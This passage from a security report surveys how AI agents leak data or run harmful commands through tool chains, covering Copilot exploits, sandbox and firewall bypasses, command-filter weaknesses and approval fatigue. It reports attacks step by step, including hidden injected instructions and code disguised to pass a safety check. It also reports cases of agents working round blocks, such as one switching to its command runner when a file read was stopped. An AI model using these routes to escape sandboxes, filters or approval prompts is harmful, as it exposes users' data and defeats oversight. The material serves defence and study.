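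Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's work email, chats and files, has had several such leaks. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes one through its preview of HTML, the language of web pages, which Microsoft has since patched. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) described three more in *ReLeak*, written for the network security company Cato Networks. In each, the attacker sends an email that the victim need not open, and Copilot retrieves it while answering an ordinary request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft patched the three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no use against real customers. The same team had disclosed a similar flaw a year earlier, and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread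 Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made". These repeated leaks suggest that patching one route at a time is a slow way to remove the third ability.

### Records that outsiders can read

An agent can also put private data where an outsider can collect it. In the GitHub attack mentioned earlier, the agent put the data in a public commit or pull request. Willison points out that GitHub's MCP server supplied all three abilities by itself.

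*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no step looks malicious. It involves DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. DNS records can also hold short text, and companies often publish a code there to prove to another service that they own a domain. In the example, an agent is working through a runbook, a written list of maintenance steps.

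1. The runbook tells the agent to update a DNS record with a "deployment check" value from a local file. This sounds like the codes that companies publish all the time.
2. The agent reads the file. It has permission to do so, and reading files is routine.
3. The value is really the server's API credential, a secret that gives its holder access to the server's services. The agent has only the runbook's description and a string of characters, which could easily pass for a verification code.
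4. The agent writes the value into the DNS record. It has permission to do this too, and DNS updates are a normal part of maintenance.
5. Whoever controls the domain reads the record and now has the credential. If the record is public, as most are, so can anyone else who looks it up.

The credential leaves in step 4, but a reviewer would see nothing wrong with that call without knowing what the agent read in step 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that permission to read a value does not establish permission to transmit it. Limiting the agent's network access would not help if the update goes to the company's usual DNS provider, which the agent must be able to reach. Keeping out untrusted content would not help either, unless someone had thought to treat the runbook as untrusted. Zhang and colleagues' defence, AGATE, instead checks where the data in a call came from.

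### Approved destinations that serve everyone

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can by default send web traffic only to a list of approved domains. The list includes Anthropic's own API, which programs use to run its models and store files. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor put an API key from an attacker's account in the injected instructions and had the agent use it to upload the user's files. The list allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's API, but the key placed the files in the attacker's account.

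In November 2025, PromptArmor found a simpler case in Google's coding tool, Antigravity. Its browser's default list of permitted sites included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it. In June, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* on SearchLeak, an attack that sent data from Copilot out through Microsoft's search engine. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that a single click by the victim could expose login codes, emails and meeting details.

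Approving a domain therefore doesn't ensure that only approved recipients get the data. A large service has millions of customers on the same domain, and an attacker can become one of them.

### What an egress filter can inspect

Egress control limits which network destinations a program or tool can reach. How well it works depends on where the filter is placed and how much of each request it can read.

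| Filter | Where it sits | What it can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on a tool's arguments | Harness | The address and content the model passes to that tool | Traffic from programs the agent runs; images the application loads |
| Image and link rules | Application that displays the answer | Addresses in the answer | Traffic from tools and programs |
| Hostname filter | Outside the sandbox | The site name given when a connection opens | The account, the page and the content |
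| Decrypting filter | Outside the sandbox | The whole web request | Whose account it is, without a rule for that; what the recipient does next |

A filter inside the sandbox is a poor choice because the code it restricts may be able to switch it off. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) explains how the hosting company Vercel avoids this. Vercel Sandbox runs code in a microVM, a small virtual machine, and runs the firewall outside it on the host. The host sends all outgoing TCP connections (the kind that carry most web traffic) and DNS queries through the firewall, and code in the microVM cannot change this routing.

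Encryption limits what such a firewall can read. A program normally sends the hostname it wants in plain text when it opens an encrypted connection. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the firewall checks that name against its list of approved domains and, for an ordinary entry, passes the connection on without decrypting it. The program can then request a different site on the same servers through the encrypted connection, which is called domain fronting. Many providers reject such requests, but Vercel warns that its firewall does not prevent them by default.

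Some filters decrypt the traffic. Cloudflare (2026) introduced one for its sandboxes in April. Each sandbox trusts its own certificate authority, which lets the filter read and change requests. Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains with special rules. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says that a decrypting proxy could catch stolen data in uploads, but that GitHub chose one that does not decrypt because decryption requires installing a certificate.

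Decryption alone would not have stopped the Claude Cowork attack, because an upload with the attacker's key looks much like one with the user's. A better remedy is to keep keys outside the sandbox and have the filter insert the owner's key into each request. If the filter replaces any key that the code supplied, an upload to an approved service goes to the owner's account. Code in the sandbox also never holds a key it could steal. Vercel and Cloudflare both offer this kind of insertion, but Vercel lets requests that match no rule through unchanged, so the rules need care. Who can change where the keys go also matters. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a flaw, now fixed, that could let a malicious update to an already approved agent kit redirect keys to an attacker's server.

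DNS needs its own limits because a lookup can carry data out even when the firewall blocks connections to the attacker's site. When a program looks up a name, the query eventually reaches the server responsible for that domain, so an attacker who runs that server receives any data placed in the name. In *Cracks in the Bedrock*, Hadad (2026) used this method to get data out of Amazon's AgentCore sandbox despite its network isolation mode. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Amazon responded to one researcher's finding about its sandbox mode by changing the documentation's description rather than repairing the sandbox, and sent the researcher a $100 gift card.

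Strict lists make agents less useful. McKerchar notes that a tight list prevents an agent from doing research or trying new services, and that someone has to update the list for every new integration. Tuttle suggests changing access during a task, so that a sandbox can download what it needs during setup and then lose its connection before untrusted code runs. That seems a sensible compromise for coding, but it does little for an agent that has to search the web throughout the task. Vercel allows all traffic by default, so customers get these protections only if they set a policy.

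### The Vercel Sandbox finding

On 12 October 2026 the security startup AIR published a way to get data past Vercel's firewall through a server on the approved list (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). In AIR's demonstration, code in the sandbox sent the approved server a specially made certificate, a digital document used to prove identity in an encrypted connection. The certificate made that server send a request carrying the data to the attacker's server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server itself, so the firewall handled only a permitted connection.

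A certificate can contain web addresses for the recipient to consult while checking it, and AIR probably exploited this feature. If so, the attack needs an approved server that follows such addresses, and a customer's exposure depends on which servers it has approved. AIR calls this a flaw in the filter, which is fair because Vercel offers the filter as protection against exfiltration. But the filter can't control what another company's server does after receiving a request.

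AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out, because it appeared to be longstanding. If it was, it was probably still there after a public contest to find such bugs. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) reports that Vercel had invited hackers to defeat the firewall between 18 August and 1 September, for up to $50,000 per bug.

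### Code execution opens more exits

A command runner with network access gives an agent most of these ways to send data out. A program can contact any server the machine can reach, and can split or encode the data first to get past a filter that detects recognisable secrets. It can also copy long secrets more reliably than a model can, as the GitHub issue case showed.

Blocking the web tool achieves little if the agent's command runner can still fetch the same address. In the Antigravity case, a rule stopped the file reader from opening a file of credentials but did not apply to the command runner. The model switched to the command runner, reasoning that it might work because it operated at a different level.

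Network limits have to cover everything the code can reach, and they have to work in practice. In one of the ReLeak attacks, code sent data out even though, as AIAIAI.FYI notes, Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar failure, in which a malicious Skill (an add-on that gives the agent instructions for a task) fetched commands from an attacker's server and sent back email, files and chat history.

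### ChatMate: a two-way channel out of Copilot

In August 2026 the security company Rubrik published ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that started with a Word document. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) explains that the document hid instructions in white text on a white background. When an employee uploaded it for an ordinary task, Copilot followed the instructions and ran the attacker's code in the sandbox where it normally does calculations and builds files.

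That sandbox had no internet access, and a safety check blocked code that seemed to be inspecting its surroundings. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, reports that the check was based on the code's apparent purpose, so the researchers made their code appear harmless. They then gained full administrator rights inside the sandbox and used a flaw in Microsoft's cloud infrastructure to break out onto the underlying server, which did have internet access.

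The researchers used that connection in both directions. The program in the sandbox passed the attacker's messages to Copilot as its output, and Copilot, following the hidden text, treated that output as its next instructions. The attacker could ask what was in the victim's calendar, read the answer and ask a follow-up question, using the victim's access to company data. Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and describes ChatMate as the first publicly documented case, but acknowledges a close predecessor, Varonis's Reprompt, which used Copilot's permitted internet access to send follow-up instructions based on earlier replies.

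Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the flaw was in Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs customers' programs on Microsoft's servers, and that it scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft paid a $48,000 bounty and patched the flaw in June, before Rubrik published. Callahan counts five stages in the attack, far more than in the Notion attack, where the agent's own search tool could reach the attacker's server. This difference is a good argument for cutting off a sandbox's network access, even though ChatMate got around it. The attacker had to break out of the sandbox to get an outside connection that other agents provide by default.

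## How dangerous tool combinations are found, and how common they are

Researchers found most of the attacks described so far by studying one product at a time. Those attacks prove that dangerous chains exist but don't show how many other agents have them. Several groups have since automated the search. Their results depend heavily on what they count, most of all on whether they treat an outsider or the user as the attacker.

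### How ChainFuzzer searches for chains

In March 2026 Wu and colleagues published ChainFuzzer, a program for testing agents whose source code is available. A fuzzer feeds software many test inputs to find those that cause unintended behavior. An agent has too many possible sequences of tool calls to try them all, so ChainFuzzer starts with the tools that could do damage and works backwards.

1. It searches each tool's code for functions that run commands or code, send network requests, query a database or fill in a page template. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can affect what such a function receives. A tool that always runs the same fixed command drops out. The ones that remain are called sink tools.
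2. For each sink tool, it looks for other tools that could supply those inputs, either by direct hand-over or through a carrier. A tool that runs a file, for example, matches any tool that can write one.
3. These rules match too many tools, because so many of them take text and return text. A language model therefore reads each candidate chain and discards those that no realistic task would follow, such as a document summariser feeding a tool that creates database indexes.
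4. It writes a request meant to lead the agent through the chain, runs the agent and compares the actual calls with the intended ones. If the agent skipped a step or looked for a file that didn't exist, a language model edits the request and ChainFuzzer tries again. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.
5. It places a test input at the start of the chain, either in the user's request or in content that a tool retrieves, and checks whether the input takes effect at the sink.

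The researchers ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenClaw, with GPT-5.1 as the model in each. The agents had 998 tools in total, including 199 sink tools. ChainFuzzer found 2,388 candidate chains and got the agents to follow 2,213 of them reliably. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. Model refusals did not reliably prevent the effects of these vulnerabilities. The search took an average of 3.4 hours per agent, so a developer could repeat it before each major release.

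The 302 multi-tool cases, 83% of the total, are the study's best-known result. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites them in arguing for rules that cover whole chains. The percentage is a share of the 365 vulnerabilities, which involved only 199 sink tools. Some tools must therefore account for more than one vulnerability, and repairing one of those tools might remove several at once. Testing each tool alone would still have missed most of what ChainFuzzer found.

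### What the 365 vulnerabilities include

Only some of these vulnerabilities resemble the calendar attack. Wu and colleagues also count cases where the user is the attacker.

| What the test input reached | Started in outside content | Started with a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| A command | 39 | 82 |
| Program code | 26 | 53 |
| The destination of a network request | 53 | 44 |
| A database query | 16 | 29 |
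| A page template | 6 | 17 |
| Total | 140 | 225 |

The 225 cases with a malicious user matter most when the agent runs on someone else's computer. A customer who gets a cloud-hosted agent to run arbitrary commands may reach the provider's systems or other customers' data. Someone who does the same to an agent on their own laptop usually gains nothing, because they could have typed the commands themselves.

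That leaves 140 cases that began in outside content, and in 65 of them the content reached a command or program code. These 65, about 18% of the total, are the closest match to attacks in which retrieved content becomes a running command. That count may still be too high. The published breakdown doesn't separate single-tool from multi-tool cases by source, so some of the 65 may have needed only one tool. The researchers could also plant test inputs in local files and database records, which a real outsider may have no way to change. For commands, they counted a success whenever the test input reached the function that runs commands, even if the command then did nothing.

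The study measures whether a chain can be reached, not how likely it is in ordinary use. ChainFuzzer wrote its requests to drive the agent along each chain. Its first drafts listed the steps to take, in order, yet in a sample of 200 chains the agent followed them in only 27% of runs. After the repairs, it did so in 95%. A user who just wants a bug fixed would presumably set off any particular chain much less often. But a rarely followed chain may still be worth closing, because an attacker can keep planting content until someone's agent picks it up.

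### How many public tools could take part in a theft

Another way to measure the problem is to count the tools that could play a part in an attack. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers, looking for any that could bring in outside text, read private data, or send data out. These correspond to the three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta.

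A language model first sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its work. This left 5,666 tools that appeared able to fill at least one role. The researchers then ran these tools in a real client, and 1,062 of them, 8.7% of all the tools, did what an attacker would need. They came from 370 servers, 27% of the total. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts or access tokens that were hard to obtain.

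The survey found 487 tools that could bring in outside text, 406 that could read private data and 190 that could send data out. Only two servers provided all three abilities, but a user can get all three by connecting servers from different vendors. Choosing one tool for each ability gives about 37.6 million combinations.

Most of those combinations would work poorly as attacks. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, mostly from popular tools, and tried each ten times in the code editor Cursor with approvals turned off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked ended with a tool for naming folders in a music collection, and the model had no natural reason to put the data there. Chains worked better when the tools plausibly belonged to the same task.

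Attack success also depended on the model. In a separate test of one representative chain, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt in all five clients, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most attempts. The number of available tools is therefore a poor estimate of how many attacks will succeed, though it indicates how much depends on the model's resistance.

*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a later, larger scan of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. It reports that chaining is common and that the resulting vulnerabilities often come from unsafe combinations of ordinary tools, and less from coding errors in individual tools.

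### Oversharing without an attacker

Combining tools can also expose data even when everyone involved is honest. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor the payment date and amount from a transaction record. The file reader returns the whole record, and the agent emails all of it, including the card number and security code.

To see how often this happens, the researchers tested five agents, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. As in ChainFuzzer, software identified chains from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data to a third party. But each request described an ordinary task, specified which data to share, and contained no attack. Three language models then judged whether the agent had sent anything the task did not require.

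The agents overshared in 759 (32%) of the 2,337 chain tests in which they followed the intended chain. Each test allowed five differently worded requests and counted as oversharing if any of them caused the agent to overshare. The rate for single runs was 26%, which better measures how often a given request led to oversharing.

Claude Code overshared in 12% of runs and Codex in 34%. Every agent used the same model, so the differences between them must come largely from the software around it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents differ in how much retrieved text they keep and pass to the next tool. The tested chains were chosen because they ended with a third party, so these percentages do not mean that a quarter of everyday tasks leak something.

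### Skills that are harmless alone and harmful together

Agents can also combine skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and sometimes code for a particular kind of task. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (June 2026), Xie, Du and colleagues tested what happens when an agent carries the result of one skill into another. They ran three tests in simulated environments and counted a success only when the agent reached a specified harmful outcome, not when it described one.

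The most relevant test paired a skill that could only look things up with one that could act. A file-audit skill might identify sensitive files, for example, and an access-management skill might then open them to more people. The researchers ran 150 such cases five times each under every condition on nine models. The harmful outcome never occurred with only the lookup skill, and it occurred in 1.4% of runs with only the acting skill. With both, it occurred in 33.6% of runs, even though the request did not tell the agent to combine them. Spelling out the combination in the request raised the rate only to 35.9%.

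The low rates for single skills are less informative than they look, because the scoring rule required the agent to discover a target and then act on that same target, which is nearly impossible with only one of the two skills. Rates also varied widely between models. With both skills and a neutral request, the rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. An average of 33.6% describes none of these models well, and the increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows that a newer version isn't necessarily safer.

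In another test, the agent had to decide whether to install a harmful skill. Without a recommendation, five models installed it in 1.1% of trials on average. After a separate review skill endorsed it, the average rose to 83.9%, although Claude Opus 4.6 installed it in only 25.2%. This test doesn't fully fit the idea of skills that are harmless alone, because a review skill that endorses harmful software is already faulty, even if it never touches the software itself.

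The remaining test measured whether advice from one skill would make an agent approve risky requests. Across 118 cases and ten models, the approval rate was 15.7% with unrelated context and 34.0% after a skill had given favourable advice but not authorisation. However, an ordinary description of the task, with no advice from another skill, also raised the rate to 27.0%. In a subset of 52 cases, the rate was 18.4% when a skill reported only plain findings and 14.6% with unrelated context. More of the increase therefore seems to come from how the request is presented than from combining skills.

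### When the user spreads a harmful goal over several turns

In Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC), the attacker is the person giving the agent its instructions, perhaps through a stolen or shared account. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the attacker asks the agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists. Later the attacker asks it to delete all the compressed files. Each request seems routine, but together they delete both copies of the document.

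This kind of chain is dangerous because each call changes the situation for the next. For example, deleting a compressed file is harmless unless earlier calls have left it as the only copy of its contents. Unlike the chains that began in outside content, this kind doesn't need a stranger's text to enter through a retrieval tool, or one tool's output to pass into another's arguments.

The researchers had a language model plan chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful. A second component ran each call in a test environment to check that it worked, and a third wrote innocent-sounding requests leading up to the last call. The agent under test was given a made-up conversation in which it appeared to have already carried out the earlier calls, and the attacker then had three turns to obtain the final one.

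Across 483 cases and eight models, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. A comparison on 390 cases suggests that the chain itself was responsible for only part of this. The attack succeeded in 95.1% of those cases with the made-up conversation, while a single request for the final step, without that conversation, succeeded in 72.8%. The models included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which are now well behind the best available. GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked.

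The attacker in these tests also knew what files and data the agent had. Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on real MCP tools in which the attacker had to find that out during the conversation, and the success rate against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5%. An attacker who improvised instead of preparing a chain in advance succeeded 12.5% of the time. These lower rates are probably more realistic for someone who has just taken over an account.

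Instructing the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each call cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% on the attacker's first attempt. By the third attempt, the rate was back up to 86.7%.

In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the STAC design in a wider benchmark with newer models. Their attacker had up to 20 turns and could revise its requests when progress stalled. The tool-chaining attack succeeded in 73.3% of cases against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 94.6% against GPT-5.1 and 96.3% against Qwen-3.

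AgentLAB also tested instructions planted in retrieved content over several turns. Those attacks never succeeded against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and succeeded in 21.5% of cases against GPT-5.1. A model can evidently resist instructions from outsiders and still carry out harmful requests from its user. This is unsurprising, since users are normally entitled to compress and delete their own files, and an agent that questioned every such request would be tiresome to use. The high STAC success rates should therefore not serve as estimates for attacks like the calendar event, where the instructions come from an outsider.

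### How combinations grow with the number of tools

An agent with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools and n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered triples. The order matters because an agent can leak a private file by reading it and then posting to a website, but not by posting first. The table shows how long one person would need to review every combination at one minute each.

| Tools | Ordered pairs | Time for pairs | Ordered triples | Time for triples |
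|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.5 hours | 720 | 12 hours |
| 50 | 2,450 | 41 hours | 117,600 | 1,960 hours |
| 100 | 9,900 | 165 hours | 970,200 | 16,170 hours |

The agents that Wu and colleagues tested had about 50 tools each, too many for a person to check every combination. At one minute per check, a reviewer could cover the individual tools in under an hour, but would need a working week for the ordered pairs and about a year for the ordered triples. Connecting one more tool would add 100 pairs and 7,350 triples, or another three weeks of work. These estimates leave out longer chains and chains that use the same tool twice.

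Most pairs of tools have no useful connection. Lin and colleagues had people examine four sets of tools containing 233 functions. One function could supply data the other needed in only 720 of the 13,682 possible ordered pairs within those sets, or about 5%. At that rate, an agent with 50 tools would have about 129 connected pairs, which a person could review in a little over two hours. ChainFuzzer's filtering left a similar number to review, an average of 119 candidate chains per agent.

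It would be risky to skip the connections that merely look unlikely to cause harm. Xie and colleagues give a rough formula for the chance that at least one of N paths leads to harm, where r is the average risk per path:

R = 1 − (1 − r)^N

If each of the 129 connected pairs had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one would cause harm would be about 12%. The researchers call the formula an approximation because real failures are not independent, but it shows how small risks accumulate.

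Manual review therefore seems practical only after software has narrowed the list, and the software will miss some combinations. The program that Lin and colleagues used missed 67 of the 720 real connections, typically because the tools' descriptions did not make them clear. ChainFuzzer needs each tool's source code, which the operator of a remote MCP server may not provide. It also checks for only five kinds of effect, which do not include sending a secret to an approved recipient, so it would not have flagged the credential published in a DNS record. With any method, a company has to repeat the search whenever someone connects another server.

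## Command filters and approval prompts

Most harnesses try to stop dangerous tool chains by checking one command at a time. When the model requests a command, the harness runs it immediately, prompts the user for approval, or refuses.

### How a harness decides

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, took apart eight widely used coding agents, which they do not name. The usual procedure has three steps:

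1. The harness checks the user's approval setting. If approvals are off, the command runs. Some agents also offer a setting in which a language model judges whether the command is safe.
2. If approvals are on, the harness splits the line into separate commands. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, accepts several on one line, so a forbidden command could otherwise ride along with an allowed one.
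3. The harness compares each command with an allowlist of commands that may run without approval. It asks the user about the rest.

Many harnesses add a denylist of commands or patterns. Claude Code checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only commands that run without an approval prompt.

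Codex matches its rules against a parsed list of arguments instead of the raw text. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. Codex treats anything more complicated as a single command, so a rule that allows one part of the script does not allow the whole. This is sensible because the harness can't interpret such text reliably.

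### Why a program's name does not fix what it does

Many everyday programs can write files or start other programs with the right option. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them or run a command on each one. An allowlist that contains only the name `find` permits all of this. In an argument injection attack, an outsider influences the arguments of an allowed program to make it do something the developer did not mean to allow.

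In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* described such attacks on three popular agents, which it did not name because the vendors were still dealing with the reports. In each case, a single prompt led to code execution without the approval the agent should have required. The security firm typed the prompts directly, but says they also work when planted in code comments or repositories.

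The first agent could run a project's tests with any options, including one that names another program to launch them. The second had a stricter filter, which blocked well-known options for running programs and required approval to create a file. But it did not check the options of two other allowed programs, one of which could write a file and the other execute it. Together they made a tool chain inside the allowlist.

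The third agent used a dedicated search function, which took a search term from the model and built the command itself. The function didn't mark the term as data, so the search program treated a term that looked like an option as one. Programmers can prevent this by putting a standard separator before the term, which tells the program that everything after it is data. The separator doesn't help when the model has a legitimate reason to choose the options.

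Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox first. Where that isn't possible, it prefers dedicated functions with separators to a list of "safe" commands. It calls such lists "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox.

Claude Code now handles some of these cases. A general rule allowing `find` doesn't cover its options that delete files or run commands. But Anthropic warns that patterns meant to restrict arguments are "fragile". For example, a rule that limits a download program to GitHub may fail if the options come in a different order. Similarly, rules that deny access to a file cover the built-in file tools and recognised commands, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

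### GuardFall: filters that misread the command

A shell rewrites a command before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any nested commands to insert their output. A filter that searches the original text for forbidden patterns therefore checks something different from what the shell will run.

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, tested eleven open-source agents for this weakness. Ten could let a dangerous command reach the user's machine, but only five of those had a filter that misread commands. The others had no filter or relied on a container, an isolated environment for running programs.

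| Agents | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode, Goose | Forbidden patterns compared with the raw text | Nearly all test commands passed, including 16 of 16 for opencode and 22 of 23 for Goose |
| Cline (with its optional filter), Roo Code | Command split into words before matching | 2 of 13 passed for Cline and 4 of 18 for Roo Code |
| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | User approval only | No protection once commands run automatically |
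| OpenHands, SWE-agent | Container | Host protected unless the user chose to run commands locally |
| Continue | Five-step check of the parsed command | 0 of 21 ran without permission |

Continue's check follows the shell's own reading of the command more closely:

1. It splits the command into words as the shell would, so quotation marks can't disguise a program's name.
2. If the command contains variables, it asks the user.
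3. It extracts nested commands and checks them too. The whole command can't get a more permissive result than a command nested inside it.
4. If the output of one command feeds into a program that executes code, it asks the user.
5. It refuses a fixed list of destructive commands, whatever the user's settings.

This approach still misses some commands nested inside quoted text, and many unusual options that make an ordinary program destructive. It also prompts for approval of harmless commands, such as those that refer to the user's home directory by a variable, which encourages people to turn approvals off. In a live test of 24 commands, Continue's default mode blocked or prompted for all of them. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, which skips the prompts, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run.

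The attacks also required the model to request the command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt requests but often complied when the same command appeared to be part of a routine build.

In one of Adversa AI's demonstrations, an outsider proposed a change to a project's build file that made its tests delete the cloud credentials on the machine. An agent running automatically then started the tests with the ordinary command `make test`. As in the calendar attack, the dangerous instruction was in the build file. Even Continue's five steps would not find it there, because they examine only the command.

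Trail of Bits' advice to start with a sandbox seems better supported than Adversa AI's claim that this kind of check is the only sound defence for an agent that works directly on a developer's machine. Adversa AI objects that developers often turn containers off for convenience, and it is right that a container protects nothing once it is off. But a filter that can't tell what a build file will do is not enough either.

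### The same mistakes in many products

Lee and colleagues reported 15 security issues across the agents they studied. One harness searched for an allowed name anywhere in the command line, including in text that the shell would ignore. Another let the model specify whether its command needed approval, so injected text could instruct the model to skip approval. A third kept its approval setting in a project file that the agent could edit. By combining such weaknesses, the researchers ran arbitrary commands in five of the eight agents and took files from anywhere on the machine in four, all without the user's approval.

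One agent also let third-party extensions set whether their own tools required approval. Of the ten most-installed extensions that provided tools, seven did not require it. An approval setting that appears to cover the whole agent may therefore not apply to some of its tools.

At Black Hat Asia 2026, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman presented a larger collection of findings from their work at Palo Alto Networks in *Bad Vibes*. They had made 26 reports of command injection in 16 products, 43 of file-access problems and 13 of sandbox escapes. Many of these were the same few mistakes in different products, so the totals are a better measure of how common the mistakes are than of how many kinds exist.

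Their account of Gemini CLI shows why such filters are hard to repair. Gemini CLI was supposed to parse commands for PowerShell, a Windows shell, and check each one against its allowlist, but a bug made it use a different shell and check only the start of the line. After Google fixed this, the parser found ordinary commands but missed programs started through PowerShell's programming features, because it did not classify those features as commands.

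The reports led to 18 CVE entries, including some not yet public, and about $50,000 in bounties. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most large vendors fixed bugs quickly, but not everyone considered prompt injection leading to code execution a severe problem. They also point out that allowlisted commands usually run outside the agent's sandbox. In Codex, for example, an "allow" rule lets a command run without the sandbox. A mistake in the filter can therefore also let a harmful command bypass the sandbox.

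### What the user sees

When a harness can't classify a command, it asks the user to decide, though the user often has no better information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a meaningful decision. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

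Each approval prompt also covers only one step, so the user may never see what the whole chain does. A user could approve every step of the DNS example, or all but the last call in the chains that Li and colleagues built, without seeing anything harmful.

Trail of Bits recommends that harnesses consult the user again when a chain of calls looks suspicious. To do this well, a harness would have to check earlier calls and tell the user where the command's contents came from. Taint tracking, covered later, is one way to record that information.

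Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their permission decisions. They recommend prompts that make an action's consequences clear, including whether the user can undo it. They also want tools to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. This distinction matters in the calendar attack, where the user had allowed the command runner but never asked for a build.

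### Why repeated prompts lose their value

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to single commands.

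Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make automated approval the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Those who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and a real attacker would use less obvious ones.

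*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, did this more often than those who did not. The survey doesn't establish why, but more warnings about the danger seem unlikely to solve the problem.

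A "don't ask again" button can turn a tired user's approval into a permanent rule. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing any command.

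Asking users to write rules before the work starts may not help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with a simulated agent that took actions beyond the user's request. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants' rules blocked fewer of these actions than either asking for approval of each action or letting a model decide. Participants had approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

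### Letting a model approve commands

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, itself a language model, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not their results, which keeps text on a malicious page from influencing it directly. The classifier treats commands joined on one line as a single action, and if the agent writes a file and then runs it, the classifier is meant to judge the file's contents. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, that would let commands skip the classifier.

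The classifier can catch some chains that a list of command names would miss, but without the tool results it can't always tell where a value in a command came from. In Friendly Fire, Claude Code in auto mode ran a hostile program that was already in the project folder.

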